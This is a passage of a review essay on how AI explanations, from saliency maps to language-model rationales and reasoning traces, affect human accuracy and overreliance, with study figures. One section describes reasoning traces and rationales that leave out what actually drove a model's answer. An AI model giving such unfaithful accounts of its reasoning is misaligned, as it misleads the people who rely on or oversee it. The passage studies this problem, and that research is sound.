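The practitioners in the prescription study expressed the clearest preferences about form. One found a local explanation easier to read when it combined all the facts about a patient's history into a single value. Others wanted to choose how many factors to see, or to decide for themselves what made two patients similar. One asked for a short narrative that summarized several classes at once. These preferences are reasonable, but Naiseh did not test whether following them would improve decisions, and the ratings of counterfactuals are a reason not to assume it would.

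*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared formats of AI advice in an experiment with 101 US radiologists. Each radiologist received 20 cases, all with a short description and a scan. One group had no AI. The others saw advice from GPT-4, an older language model that can read images, in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a brief reason for each, or a step-by-step explanation leading to one diagnosis.

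Radiologists with the step-by-step account were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. They also did better than those who saw a single diagnosis, by 7.2 points, and those who saw the list, by 9.7 points. This looks like strong evidence for one format, but the researchers had to prompt the model differently for each, and that changed its answers:

| Format | Average length | Model's own accuracy |
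|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 63 words | 75% |
| List of five | 209 words | 65% for its first choice, 80% for all five |
| Step by step | 189 words | 80% |

The step-by-step group therefore had better advice as well as a different explanation. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which the model was equally right or wrong in every format, radiologists scored 94.0% with the step-by-step account, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with a single diagnosis. The step-by-step account no longer had a significant effect. This comparison is also flawed, because it drops the cases in which the formats differed most. Another analysis, which kept all the cases and adjusted for whether the model was right, still favoured the step-by-step account.

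The radiologists' response to errors is harder to explain by the quality of the advice. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, they adopted it 63% of the time if the explanation was factually correct and 80% if it wasn't. They followed a wrong single diagnosis 25% to 31% of the time and a wrong step-by-step account 30% of the time. Length can't explain the difference, because the list and the step-by-step account were about equally long. The list may have given the impression that the alternatives had already been carefully considered. But the model was wrong on only four to seven of the 20 cases in each format, and not on the same ones, so a few convincing errors could have produced much of the difference.

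Interactivity is harder still to isolate. Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, asked 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students to decide whether security alerts were real threats. Each handled four alerts with each of four kinds of explanation:

| Explanation | Correct decisions | Time per alert | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 s | 37.5 |
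| Two or three sentences of text | 71% | 16.7 s | 42.1 |
| Counterfactual, in some cases with sliders | 78% | 21.2 s | 58.3 |
| Confidence display, with text on request | 82% | 19.1 s | 49.6 |

The last design did significantly better than the confidence display or text alone. It also did better than the counterfactual, but that difference was not statistically significant. The design showed the least demanding information first and let analysts open the rest, which seems sensible for people who handle many alerts. Participants found counterfactuals the most tiring, but some analysts praised them as the clearest way to test the AI's logic against their own.

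The evidence is thin, however. Each person saw only four alerts per design, so one mistake lowers their score by 25 points. There was no group without explanations, so the study can't show whether any design was better than having none. The questionnaire that the study describes as a measure of trust calibration shows only how much people trusted the system. The counterfactual differed from the text both in class and in whether people could move a slider, so either difference could explain its higher accuracy.

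*Effects of interactivity and presentation on review-based explanations for recommendations* (2021) reports an experiment with a better design for this question. Participants saw explanations as a table, a bar chart or text, each in a more interactive and a less interactive version. Testing all six combinations lets researchers tell whether interactivity matters more for charts than for text. But the experiment measured how people perceived the system and its explanations, including whether they found them transparent and satisfying. Such perceptions predicted decisions badly in the X-ray and prescription studies, so an interaction between presentation and interactivity in these ratings would not reveal which combination helps people catch errors.

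### How expertise changes the effect

The same explanation can inform an expert and persuade a beginner. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports on a study in *Nature Medicine* in which lay people and primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. Some saw only the AI's diagnosis, while others also saw text from a language model or pictures of similar conditions.

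Text explanations increased the AI's influence on lay people, whether it was right or wrong. When the AI was right, text raised their accuracy by 13.4%, more than the diagnosis alone or the similar pictures did. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1% with text, compared with 14.6% with the diagnosis alone. Lay people also often became more confident in their wrong answers.

Physicians resisted explanations that conflicted with their own judgement. Their accuracy improved by 17.7% with text explanations and by 25.8% with the diagnosis alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the text brought their confidence closer to their accuracy. A physician can compare a sentence about a mole's border with what she sees and knows, while a lay reader can judge only whether it sounds right.

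If this holds elsewhere, results from online volunteers may overstate the danger of text for specialists. The X-ray participants had medical training but were not radiologists, and text still led them to accept more errors. Rajhans also noticed that inexperienced participants sometimes accepted text uncritically, whereas professionals preferred explanations they could probe, though with 12 people in each group this is weak evidence.

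### Does personality matter?

Researchers have also studied the role of *need for cognition*, a personality trait reflecting how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. People with more of it might read explanations more carefully and so gain more from them. In the loan study, Cau and Spano measured the trait with six questions and split participants at the median. The two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or in how hard they found the task. Both said the loan details mattered most to their decisions, followed by the explanation and then the AI's recommendation, confidence and accuracy.

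Their later paper, *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025), found that when the AI was right, feature attributions helped people somewhat more than what the paper calls model-centric explanations, whatever the AI's confidence. It combined data from 146 participants in the loan study with data from 96 people who had screened job applicants. The published model implies an increase in correct decisions from about 49% to 59% when confidence was low, and from 73% to 81% when it was high.

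The personality effect appeared when the AI was wrong and its confidence was low. Attributions reduced overreliance from roughly 28% to 11% among people with a low need for cognition, who dislike effortful thinking. Among those with a high need for cognition, who enjoy it, overreliance rose from 17% to about 24%. Perhaps this second group studied the attributions closely enough to find a justification for the wrong answer.

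It is too early to design products around this result, which comes from 133 decisions divided among four groups and is only just significant (p = 0.041). The comparison is also less clean than the paper's title suggests. In the loan task, the "model-centric" explanation was an if-then rule that accounted for one application, so by the usual definition it was also local. The finding for that task therefore concerns attributions and rules rather than local and global explanations.

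Other results on need for cognition conflict, and the form of the explanations may be one reason. Cau and Spano describe two experiments by Millecamp and colleagues on music recommendations. In the first, users had to open the explanations themselves. Explanations made people with a low need for cognition more confident in the playlists they created, and people with a high need less confident. In the second, the explanations were always visible, and this difference disappeared. Millecamp and colleagues suggest that having to ask for an explanation may bring out differences between people.

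### Combinations tested so far

To separate the effects of two features of an explanation, an experiment must vary one while holding the other fixed. Three of the experiments below did this: one with text and saliency maps for X-rays, one with charts and words for online claims, and one with layout and interactivity for recommendations. The rest compared whole designs that differed in several ways at once, so they can't show which feature made the difference. Some of them also tested whether the results depended on the reader or on whether the recommendation was right.

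| Experiment | What it combined | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Kayser and colleagues | Text with or without a map, for right and wrong findings | Text and map carried different content |
| *Effects of interactivity and presentation on review-based explanations for recommendations* | Table, chart or text, with more or less interactivity | Measured perceptions, not decisions |
| Cau and Spano, reanalysis | Type of explanation and need for cognition | 133 decisions; a rule counted as model-centric |
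| DHInsights, on the skin study | Text or similar pictures, for lay people and physicians | Class and modality changed together |
| Naiseh, prescriptions | Four classes, for right and wrong recommendations | Each class had its own layout |
| Cau and Spano, loans | Four kinds of explanation, for right and wrong recommendations | Each kind had its own layout; benefit found only afterwards |
| Robbemond and colleagues | Charts, text, speech and two mixtures | AI always right; charts lacked the verdict in words |
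| Spitzer and colleagues | Three formats of written advice | Accuracy of the advice changed with the format |
| Rajhans | Four designs for security alerts | Class, modality and interactivity changed together |

None of these experiments crosses class with modality, as the invented example does. A researcher would have to show the same counterfactual as a table and as a sentence, and do the same with a feature attribution, to find out whether counterfactuals are hard to read in general or only in a table. None of the experiments varied the order of the factors in a list either, although some clinicians read only the first few. Speech produced the highest accuracy in the only experiment that included it, but that experiment never gave anyone a wrong recommendation, so the effect of speech when the AI is wrong remains untested here.

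## What happens when an explanation is fluent but wrong?

When doctors read chest X-rays with an AI's help, text explanations made them more likely to accept its errors. Language models can now produce such text in seconds, whether the answer is right or wrong. An explanation can also be wrong when the recommendation is right. The decision then turns out well, so nobody has an immediate reason to notice the mistake, but the person may learn something false and rely on it later.

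### Wrong reasons for right answers

In *Don't be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) tested whether people learn from such explanations. They had 160 online participants in the US classify photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Everyone read a description of the three styles, then classified six buildings alone, twelve with whatever help their group received, and another six alone.

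One group had no AI. The other three saw recommendations from the language model GPT-4o, which were always right. One of these groups also saw a correct explanation of up to three sentences. Another saw an incorrect one, which might say that an Art Nouveau building had features typical of Art Deco. At the end, participants described each style in their own words, and a language model graded the descriptions.

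| Help received | Accuracy with help | Accuracy afterwards, alone | Score for descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Recommendation only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| With correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| With incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that incorrect explanations make people worse at doing the task alone. They call this a *misinformation effect*, after the finding in psychology that false information about an event can distort people's memory of it.

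The figures only partly support this. Once the AI was gone, people who had seen incorrect explanations did worse than those who had seen correct ones, but the p-value was 0.085, which is significant only by the researchers' lenient threshold of 0.1. They did not do significantly worse than people who had seen only recommendations, and both groups' performance fell by about 23 percentage points when the help ended. Participants had also seen twelve correctly labelled buildings, and they may have learned more from those than from the text.

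The descriptions are better evidence that people absorbed the wrong reasons. The group with incorrect explanations scored significantly lower than the group with recommendations alone (p = 0.046), although not significantly lower than the other two groups. Some people given incorrect explanations apparently recognized the styles about as well as others did but were worse at saying what distinguishes the styles. Similarly, if the pharmacist's tool rightly rejects a prescription but identifies the wrong drug as the problem, the patient is safe, but the pharmacist may later object to a harmless combination.

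Incorrect explanations can also do immediate harm. While the AI was available, people who saw them were less accurate than people who saw correct ones (p = 0.021), and they overruled correct recommendations more often than any other group. This underreliance is understandable when the reason given for a recommendation is visibly wrong.

Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, studied explanations for both right and wrong answers. In their experiment, 136 people worked on questions about short texts with an AI that was right half the time. Some saw saliency maps, which highlighted words in the text. Software had computed some of the highlights from a language model, and people had made others in an earlier study. Other participants saw written explanations or no explanation.

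Participants found the human highlights more helpful than the machine ones. But those who trusted the AI more, or were more satisfied with the explanations, generally performed worse. One kind of machine highlight got the lowest ratings for helpfulness and trust, yet the people who saw it scored highest.

This correlation doesn't show that helpful explanations cause bad decisions. Performance did not differ significantly between the groups, and a simpler reason for the correlation is that when an AI is wrong half the time, anyone who misses its errors will score badly and also think well of it, whatever explanation they see. Pafla and colleagues acknowledge that the AI's low accuracy rewarded distrust. They also suggest that people judge highlights by whether they match their own idea of which words are relevant. If so, readers can judge an explanation favorably because it marks the words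 they expect, even when the answer is wrong.

### A rationale for any answer

Language models are very good at producing what a reader expects. For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) took wrong answers to 12 factual questions and asked ChatGPT why each one was correct. It gave a *rationale*, a written case for the answer, every time, and only 3 of the 12 rationales contradicted themselves. Participants rated how well each answer was justified on a scale from 1 to 7. Answers with a rationale averaged 5.52 when they were right and 5.51 when they were wrong.

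These rationales couldn't describe how the model had reached its answers, because the researchers had chosen the answers. When a model chooses its own answer, its rationale might accurately describe how it did so, but this isn't guaranteed. A language model produces text piece by piece through a long series of calculations. If it answers first and explains afterwards, the explanation is more text produced in the same way, and it may leave out whatever determined the answer.

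Suppose the pharmacist's tool is a language model. It recommends "reject" and cites only kidney function, but the patient's record also contains a colleague's note that reads "probably reject". Researchers could delete the note and run the tool again. If the recommendation changed to "confirm", the note had influenced it, and the rationale was unfaithful because it left the note out. The pharmacist can't tell this from reading the rationale.

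Many newer models write out intermediate steps, called a *reasoning trace* or chain of thought, before they answer. A trace seems more likely to be faithful than a rationale written afterwards, because the model can use the steps to produce its answer. But the steps may still leave out what influenced the answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites a 2025 paper on this point from the AI company Anthropic, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, by Chen, Benton and colleagues. Turpin and colleagues had reported unfaithful reasoning in earlier models in 2023. Palod and colleagues also cite experiments in which models reached correct answers through traces that meant nothing to a human reader.

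People who use commercial products often don't see the reasoning trace. According to Palod and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what appears to be a summary of it. A summary is faithful only if it reflects the trace and the trace reflects the model's computation. Summarizing could also remove useful warnings. For example, a summary might not mention that the model went back and forth between two answers, which would have given the reader a good reason to check.

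*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* presents two techniques for making written explanations more faithful and a method for testing whether existing measures of faithfulness are reliable. But Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that an explanation added to an opaque model can't be perfectly faithful, because if it matched the model completely, the model would no longer be opaque. They would rather have qualified experts test the system's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes.

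This argument rules out complete explanations, but an incomplete one can still be useful, for example if it reveals an outdated kidney value. Faithfulness wouldn't be enough either, because a faithful account of a bad inference can still convince someone who doesn't notice the error.

### Can readers find the errors in written reasoning?

Palod and colleagues tested this with 125 high-school graduates, who judged whether an AI's answers to eight science and mathematics problems were correct. Half of the answers were wrong. The problems came from an Indian engineering entrance exam and were meant to be too hard for participants to solve themselves.

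All the answers came from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model released in 2025. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw either the full reasoning trace, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
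| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

The figures for traces don't support the researchers' conclusion that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments for and against help people tell the difference. People who saw a trace accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw no explanation, but accepted many more right ones. By this measure, they distinguished right from wrong answers as well as people who saw arguments on both sides. Even the one-sided argument raised acceptance of right answers more than of wrong ones.

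None of these comparisons is very reliable. Each group had 25 people and made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a seven-point gap could easily be due to chance, and the main results were reported without significance tests. Showing people arguments for and against is still worth testing further, because the group that saw them accepted the fewest wrong answers.

The ratings are more worrying. Participants said that 83% of the one-sided arguments had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with only 56.5% of the traces. Yet the arguments were the least able to explain this, because a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written them after R1 answered.

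Participants judged answers less accurately when they found the trace helpful. They accepted 87% of those answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly.

The layout of the reasoning may also affect whether people find errors. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, asked 50 people to look for mistakes in reasoning by GPT-5, a model from 2025. The researchers had planted one error in some of the traces and left others intact. These were the results for three of the six layouts:

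| Layout | Planted errors located | False alarms on intact traces | Chosen as favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| A plan, then its execution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| A series of smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer more structured layouts but are better at checking plain steps. However, the difference in preference is only two people out of 50 (13 versus 11, or 26% versus 22%). The difference in locating errors is much larger, but each participant searched only one problem for errors. The researchers could also plant errors in the factual questions for only two of the six layouts, so the layouts were not all tested on the same mix of tasks. Participants also knew they were looking for errors, while people who consult an AI at work may not be looking for them.

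### Sources and contradictions

If people can't judge a rationale from the text alone, links to sources might help. In the main experiment by Kim and colleagues, 308 people each answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. Theta's answers varied in whether they were correct, whether they included a rationale, and whether they included three links.

| Shown with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
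|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Rationale | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Rationale and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

With no rationale or sources, people agreed more often with wrong answers than with right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible. A rationale raised agreement with both kinds of answer. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, as an explanation should. Adding a rationale to the sources raised agreement with wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%, which undid most of the reduction.

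Sources can help people who open them, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the AI was wrong, people answered correctly only 37.0% of the time even if they clicked on a source, compared with 24.2% if they had links but didn't click. The links may not explain the whole difference, because people who click may be more careful to begin with.

The links in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation by Liu and colleagues in which AI search engines often gave inaccurate sources and made unsupported statements. Links can reassure even people who don't read them. Participants were more confident in their final answers when a wrong recommendation came with sources (5.43 out of 7) than when it came on its own (4.92). *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that citations can raise trust even when they only weakly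 support a claim.

An explanation may also make people less likely to look at the evidence. Warren (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, studied people who checked factual claims with an AI's help and could open the evidence behind its verdicts. They relied on this evidence throughout the experiment but used it less when they also had a written explanation. They returned to it when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. This is a sensible way to save time, but it fails if a wrong explanation is fluent enough to seem complete.

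Putting evidence next to each claim doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links claims in an AI's answers about research papers to the evidence for them. With this interface, people trusted the AI less but relied on it just as much. *PaperTrail* suggests that one session may have been too short for people to learn to act on their doubts, and that they got little feedback on whether their edits improved accuracy.

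Contradictions are easier to act on because readers can spot them without looking anything up. In the experiment with Theta, one question was whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Theta answered yes, but its rationale gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the rationale contradicted itself, and with 83.3% when it didn't (p = 0.002). Only three questions had such contradictions, and the researchers had not assigned them at random, so those questions might simply have been easier.

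Users of a chat product can also ask the model to explain itself further. When Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people do this with ChatGPT, participants looked for sources and treated contradictions as a sign that the answer was unreliable. In the larger experiment that followed, people were likely to ask a follow-up question 65.3% of the time when a wrong answer came without a rationale, but only 27.6% of the time when it came with one. A convincing first reply may therefore stop people from asking the question that would expose the error.

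Kim and colleagues cite studies in which language models often changed their answers when a user questioned them or simply repeated the question. A changed answer shows that the model is unreliable on that point, but it doesn't show which answer is right.

### What makes a rationale checkable?

Some of the better evidence for written explanations comes from quiz players. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran two tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked in teams with AI systems built on language models. In one part of the game, each team agreed on an answer, then saw the answers, confidence scores and explanations of two AI systems before giving a final answer. Accuracy rose from 42.8% for the initial answers to 81.7% for the final ones.

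When an explanation cited specific clues from the question, teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often. This fits the idea that people do better when they can connect an explanation to something they can check. But Gor and colleagues point out that the explanations varied naturally between systems, so those that cited clues may have come from better systems or accompanied easier questions.

Explanations also seem to have mattered fairly little overall. One of the researchers watched recordings of the teams and noted why they revised their answers. Agreement between the AI systems accounted for 54.8% of the revisions, the players' own knowledge for 35.0%, and explanations for 4.4%.

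The researchers then compared 57 features of the explanations to see which predicted that an answer was right and which predicted that a team would choose it. Right answers tended to have explanations that were coherent and showed an understanding of the question. Teams tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or repeated words from the question. Only grounding in evidence was among the strongest predictors of both. A quotation can therefore persuade people just by being there, but it helps them judge the answer only if they consider whether it supports the conclusion.

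One question in the tournament asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One AI answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other answered nitrogen with 87%. The first AI used the right method but made an arithmetic error. Boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9, so the midpoint is element 7, nitrogen. A player who knows the atomic numbers can find the error in seconds, despite the AI's higher confidence. If the explanation had only called carbon "a natural midpoint between the two", the player would have had no calculation to check.

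The pharmacist could see the same difference in two rationales for rejecting a prescription. "Given the patient's age and overall condition, a full dose would be unwise" sounds reasonable, but it would fit thousands of patients. "Monday's blood test shows reduced kidney function, and the dosing rule requires a lower dose at that level" makes two claims she can look up. The second rationale might not be more faithful than the first, but it is much easier to verify.

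How easily she can catch a mistake also depends on what kind it is. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tests readers with reasoning that is incomplete, contradicts itself or contains inventions. For the pharmacist, these might look as follows:

| Error | Invented example | What she needs to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | The rationale calls her patient's kidney function normal, then gives poor kidney function as the reason to reject | The rationale |
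| Invention | It cites a blood test that never took place | The patient's record |
| Omission | It leaves out that the prescriber has already lowered the dose | Knowledge of what should be there |

Links to sources help most when an explanation invents something, such as a test that was never done, because the user can open the record and find that the test isn't there. They help much less when the explanation leaves out a relevant fact, since every statement in it may be true and every link may work. The user would then have to think of the missing fact or have the tool argue against its own recommendation, which helps only if the tool produces the right objection.

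## When should an explanation appear, and how easy should it be to ignore?

A pharmacist who has already studied a prescription may notice what the tool's rationale leaves out, such as the fact that the prescriber has already lowered the dose. If she reads the rationale first, she may never look for it. Designers can therefore try to improve her decisions by changing when the explanation appears, even if its content stays the same. They have at least five options:

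| Position | What the pharmacist does | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| With the recommendation | Sees "reject" and the reason as soon as she opens the prescription | She starts from the tool's answer |
| After her own answer | Decides, then sees the recommendation and the reason, and may change her mind | She defends her first answer |
| Before the recommendation | Reads that kidney function is low, then sees "reject" | It takes longer, and the reason may give the answer away |
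| On request | Clicks if she wants to see the reason | She never clicks |
| In place of a recommendation | Sees the evidence and decides for herself | She misses right answers that the tool could have given her |

The first two risks are both forms of *anchoring*, or staying too close to the first answer. People can anchor on the tool's answer in a one-step workflow, where they see the recommendation from the start, and on their own answer in a two-step workflow.

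### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing comes from medicine, where it includes checklists and pauses before a doctor settles on a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested whether similar interruptions would make people examine an AI's explanations more critically. They suspected that people rarely study each explanation and instead form a general opinion of the system and apply it to every recommendation.

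In one experiment, 199 online workers viewed photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with one that had fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI correctly identified the highest-carbohydrate ingredient 75% of the time. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognized and showed how much each suggested replacement would change the carbohydrates and flavour.

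In the simple designs, the recommendation and explanation appeared immediately. The three forcing designs made people do something first:

- answer without help, then see the AI's advice and revise if they wished;
- click a button to see the advice;
- wait 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image.

| | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to remove, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
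| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points, but people without AI still did much better on the meals the AI got wrong. When the researchers counted the whole decision, including the replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a drop that could be due to chance.

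Forcing also didn't make people more accurate overall. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals. For the meals where it was right, the averages imply that people chose the right ingredient roughly 72% of the time with immediate advice and 67% with forcing. If this estimate is right, people who had to think first also rejected more of the AI's good advice. As in the pharmacist's example, whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the tool errs and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

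People rated the forcing designs as more complex than the simple ones (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted and liked the forcing designs slightly less, though not significantly. When the AI was wrong, people tended to perform best with the designs they trusted and liked least. This is partly expected, because people who trust a system more will accept more of its errors.

Buçinca and colleagues also worried that forcing would mainly help people who already enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition. Overreliance on the AI's choice of ingredient fell from 77% to 57% among people high in this trait and from 50% to 37% among the others, but only the first drop was significant. That doesn't establish that the groups differ, though the researchers conclude that the benefit is uneven. When the AI was wrong, both groups improved by similar amounts at finding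 the right ingredient, from 8% to 29% in the first group and from 9% to 26% in the second. The clearest sign of an uneven benefit is that only the first group got significantly better at the whole decision. That group also trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the simple ones, a dislike the second group didn't show.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so this experiment doesn't show whether designers should ask for a first answer, add a button or make people wait.

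### Why the results on two-step workflows conflict

Some early evidence favoured asking people to answer first. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) had online workers use an algorithm to help predict risk for defendants awaiting trial. The most accurate predictions came from people who first predicted alone, then could revise their prediction after seeing the algorithm's estimate.

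Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) describe this gain as marginal, and their paper *Who Goes First?* reports a different pattern among experts. They asked 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. The AI gave a confidence score for each finding and flagged it with a red triangle if the score was at least 60%. It gave no reasons, so the experiment tested the timing of recommendations, not explanations. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output from the start, and eight saw it only after recording their own findings.

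Radiologists who saw the output from the start reported 71% of the flagged findings, compared with 65% in the two-step group. The effect of the flag itself is easiest to see close to the 60% threshold, where the AI's confidence barely changes but the red triangle appears:

| Share of findings that radiologists reported | Just below the threshold (55–59%) | Just above it (60–65%) |
|---|---|---|
| One-step workflow | 20% | 48% |
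| Two-step workflow | 25% | 40% |

The jump was 28 points in the one-step group and 15 in the two-step group, so the flag seems to have influenced people more when they saw it first. This happened mostly with findings that were not life-threatening. For critical findings, the two groups reported almost the same share of flags.

Resisting the flags did not make the two-step group more accurate. On the findings with the most reliable correct answers, they did slightly better than the one-step group when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and slightly worse when it was right (94% against 96%). Across all findings, accuracy was 90% with two steps and 91% with one, while the AI alone reached 94%. The groups were too small for the experiment to reliably detect such small differences.

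After recording their own findings, the radiologists revised only about 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI. The two-step group also found the AI less useful, although it took no longer than the others, averaging about three minutes per image.

*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), an experiment from the University of Bremen, found the opposite of what cognitive forcing is meant to achieve. Online participants imagined working in a student support office. They read data about 15 students and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out, with help from a simulated AI that was right about 11 of them. Half the participants used a two-step workflow, and about half of those in each workflow also saw an explanation, which named and highlighted the three facts that best fitted the AI's prediction. The analysis covered 298 people.

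People in the two-step workflow accepted more wrong recommendations. Their odds of accepting one were about 1.6 times as high, which would raise an acceptance rate of 40% to about 51%. Explanations made no significant difference to overreliance in either workflow.

Explanations did affect how much people said they trusted the AI, but the direction depended on the workflow:

| Average trust (1–5) | Without explanation | With explanation |
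|---|---|---|
| One-step workflow | 3.25 | 3.09 |
| Two-step workflow | 3.20 | 3.34 |

Trust was slightly higher with explanations in the two-step workflow and slightly lower with them in the one-step workflow. Both differences were small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, but the contrast between them was statistically significant. This contrast could help explain why earlier studies, some using one step and others two, disagree about whether explanations raise trust.

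Spillner and colleagues suggest that two steps can improve accuracy by making people agree with the AI more often, which helps when the AI is better than they are. This might fit Green and Chen's result, but it can't explain what the radiologists did, because they agreed with the AI less and were no more accurate.

A better explanation may be that a first answer gives people something to compare with the recommendation, but also something to defend. The radiologists were experts who had just worked through 33 findings, and changing an answer meant reopening a finished case. The participants in Bremen had made one choice between two options about a stranger's studies, and they switched in about 35% of disagreements. It makes sense that the radiologists defended their answers more. But this doesn't explain why people in Bremen accepted more errors with two steps than with one.

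The Bremen result also needs to be replicated before designers abandon two-step workflows. All participants saw the same students, so the increase in overreliance comes from only four wrong recommendations. The researchers also counted someone as overrelying whenever their final answer matched the AI's wrong one, even if they had made the same mistake before seeing it. The favourable result from the meal experiment combines the two-step design with two others. None of these studies gives strong evidence about what asking for a first answer does by itself.

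### When explanations change people's minds

Two-step workflows let researchers see when people change their minds. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) used the same student task to compare four conditions: no explanation, highlights in the data table, a bar chart and a written explanation. All three explanations conveyed feature attributions. The analysis included 283 people, and the two papers appear to share the participants who saw highlights or no explanation.

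The researchers had hidden an instruction in one of the explanations, telling participants to choose the answer that contradicted the data. Of the participants who received it and passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed the instruction. People who decided quickly were about as accurate as those who took longer, so they weren't simply clicking through. The instruction appeared with a student whose case was easy, and the AI's recommendation matched everyone's first answer, so participants had little reason to read on.

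The same pattern appeared throughout the task, with people spending only about half as long on their second decision when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't. An explanation therefore gets the least attention when the person and the AI have made the same mistake, and asking people to answer first doesn't help with this.

When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. Written explanations and bar charts made people more likely to switch, but not always for good reasons. Among people who saw written explanations, those with no previous experience of AI switched to right answers 76.7% of the time and to wrong ones 73.3% of the time. For those with experience, the figures were 51.1% and 36.9%.

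The comparison between formats is less reliable than it looks. The text and bar-chart groups took part in a later round that used a real, deliberately limited model instead of the simulated AI, so they may have received different advice as well as different explanations. The researchers also planned these analyses only after finding that most people had missed the hidden instruction.

One of their findings seems to conflict with their later paper, from 2026. The longer people had spent on their first answer, the less likely they were to give it up. In the later paper, the team suggested that people in the two-step workflow were more open to the AI's suggestion after taking considerable time over their own choice. Both could be true, since the first finding compares decisions within a two-step workflow and the second compares two workflows, but neither paper tests how the findings fit together.

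### Explanations without a recommendation

Leaving out the recommendation removes the easiest way to avoid thinking. Gajos and Mamykina tested this in three experiments on whether people learn about a task while an AI helps them with it (*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, 2022).

In the first experiment, people saw a recommendation and an explanation before they decided. They made better decisions than people without help, but they didn't learn. The result was the same in the second experiment, where people answered first and then saw both. In the third, people saw only an explanation and had to work out the answer themselves. Their decisions improved and they also learned.

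This suggests that people learn from an explanation when they need it to reach an answer. In the experiment on architectural styles, however, people learned even when they were given recommendations. Those recommendations were always right, so they worked as an answer key. A hospital's tool can't do that if it sometimes makes mistakes.

Many explanations either make little sense without the recommendation or reveal it. A pharmacist who reads the counterfactual "with a lower dose, the tool would confirm" can infer that the tool recommends "reject". She can infer the same from a chart with a long bar pointing towards "reject". A confidence score means nothing to her unless she knows which recommendation it refers to. The same problem arises if the tool shows an explanation first and the recommendation a moment later. She could, however, use a statement that the patient's kidney function is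 low and that the dosing rule sets a lower maximum dose at that level, because it leaves the conclusion to her.

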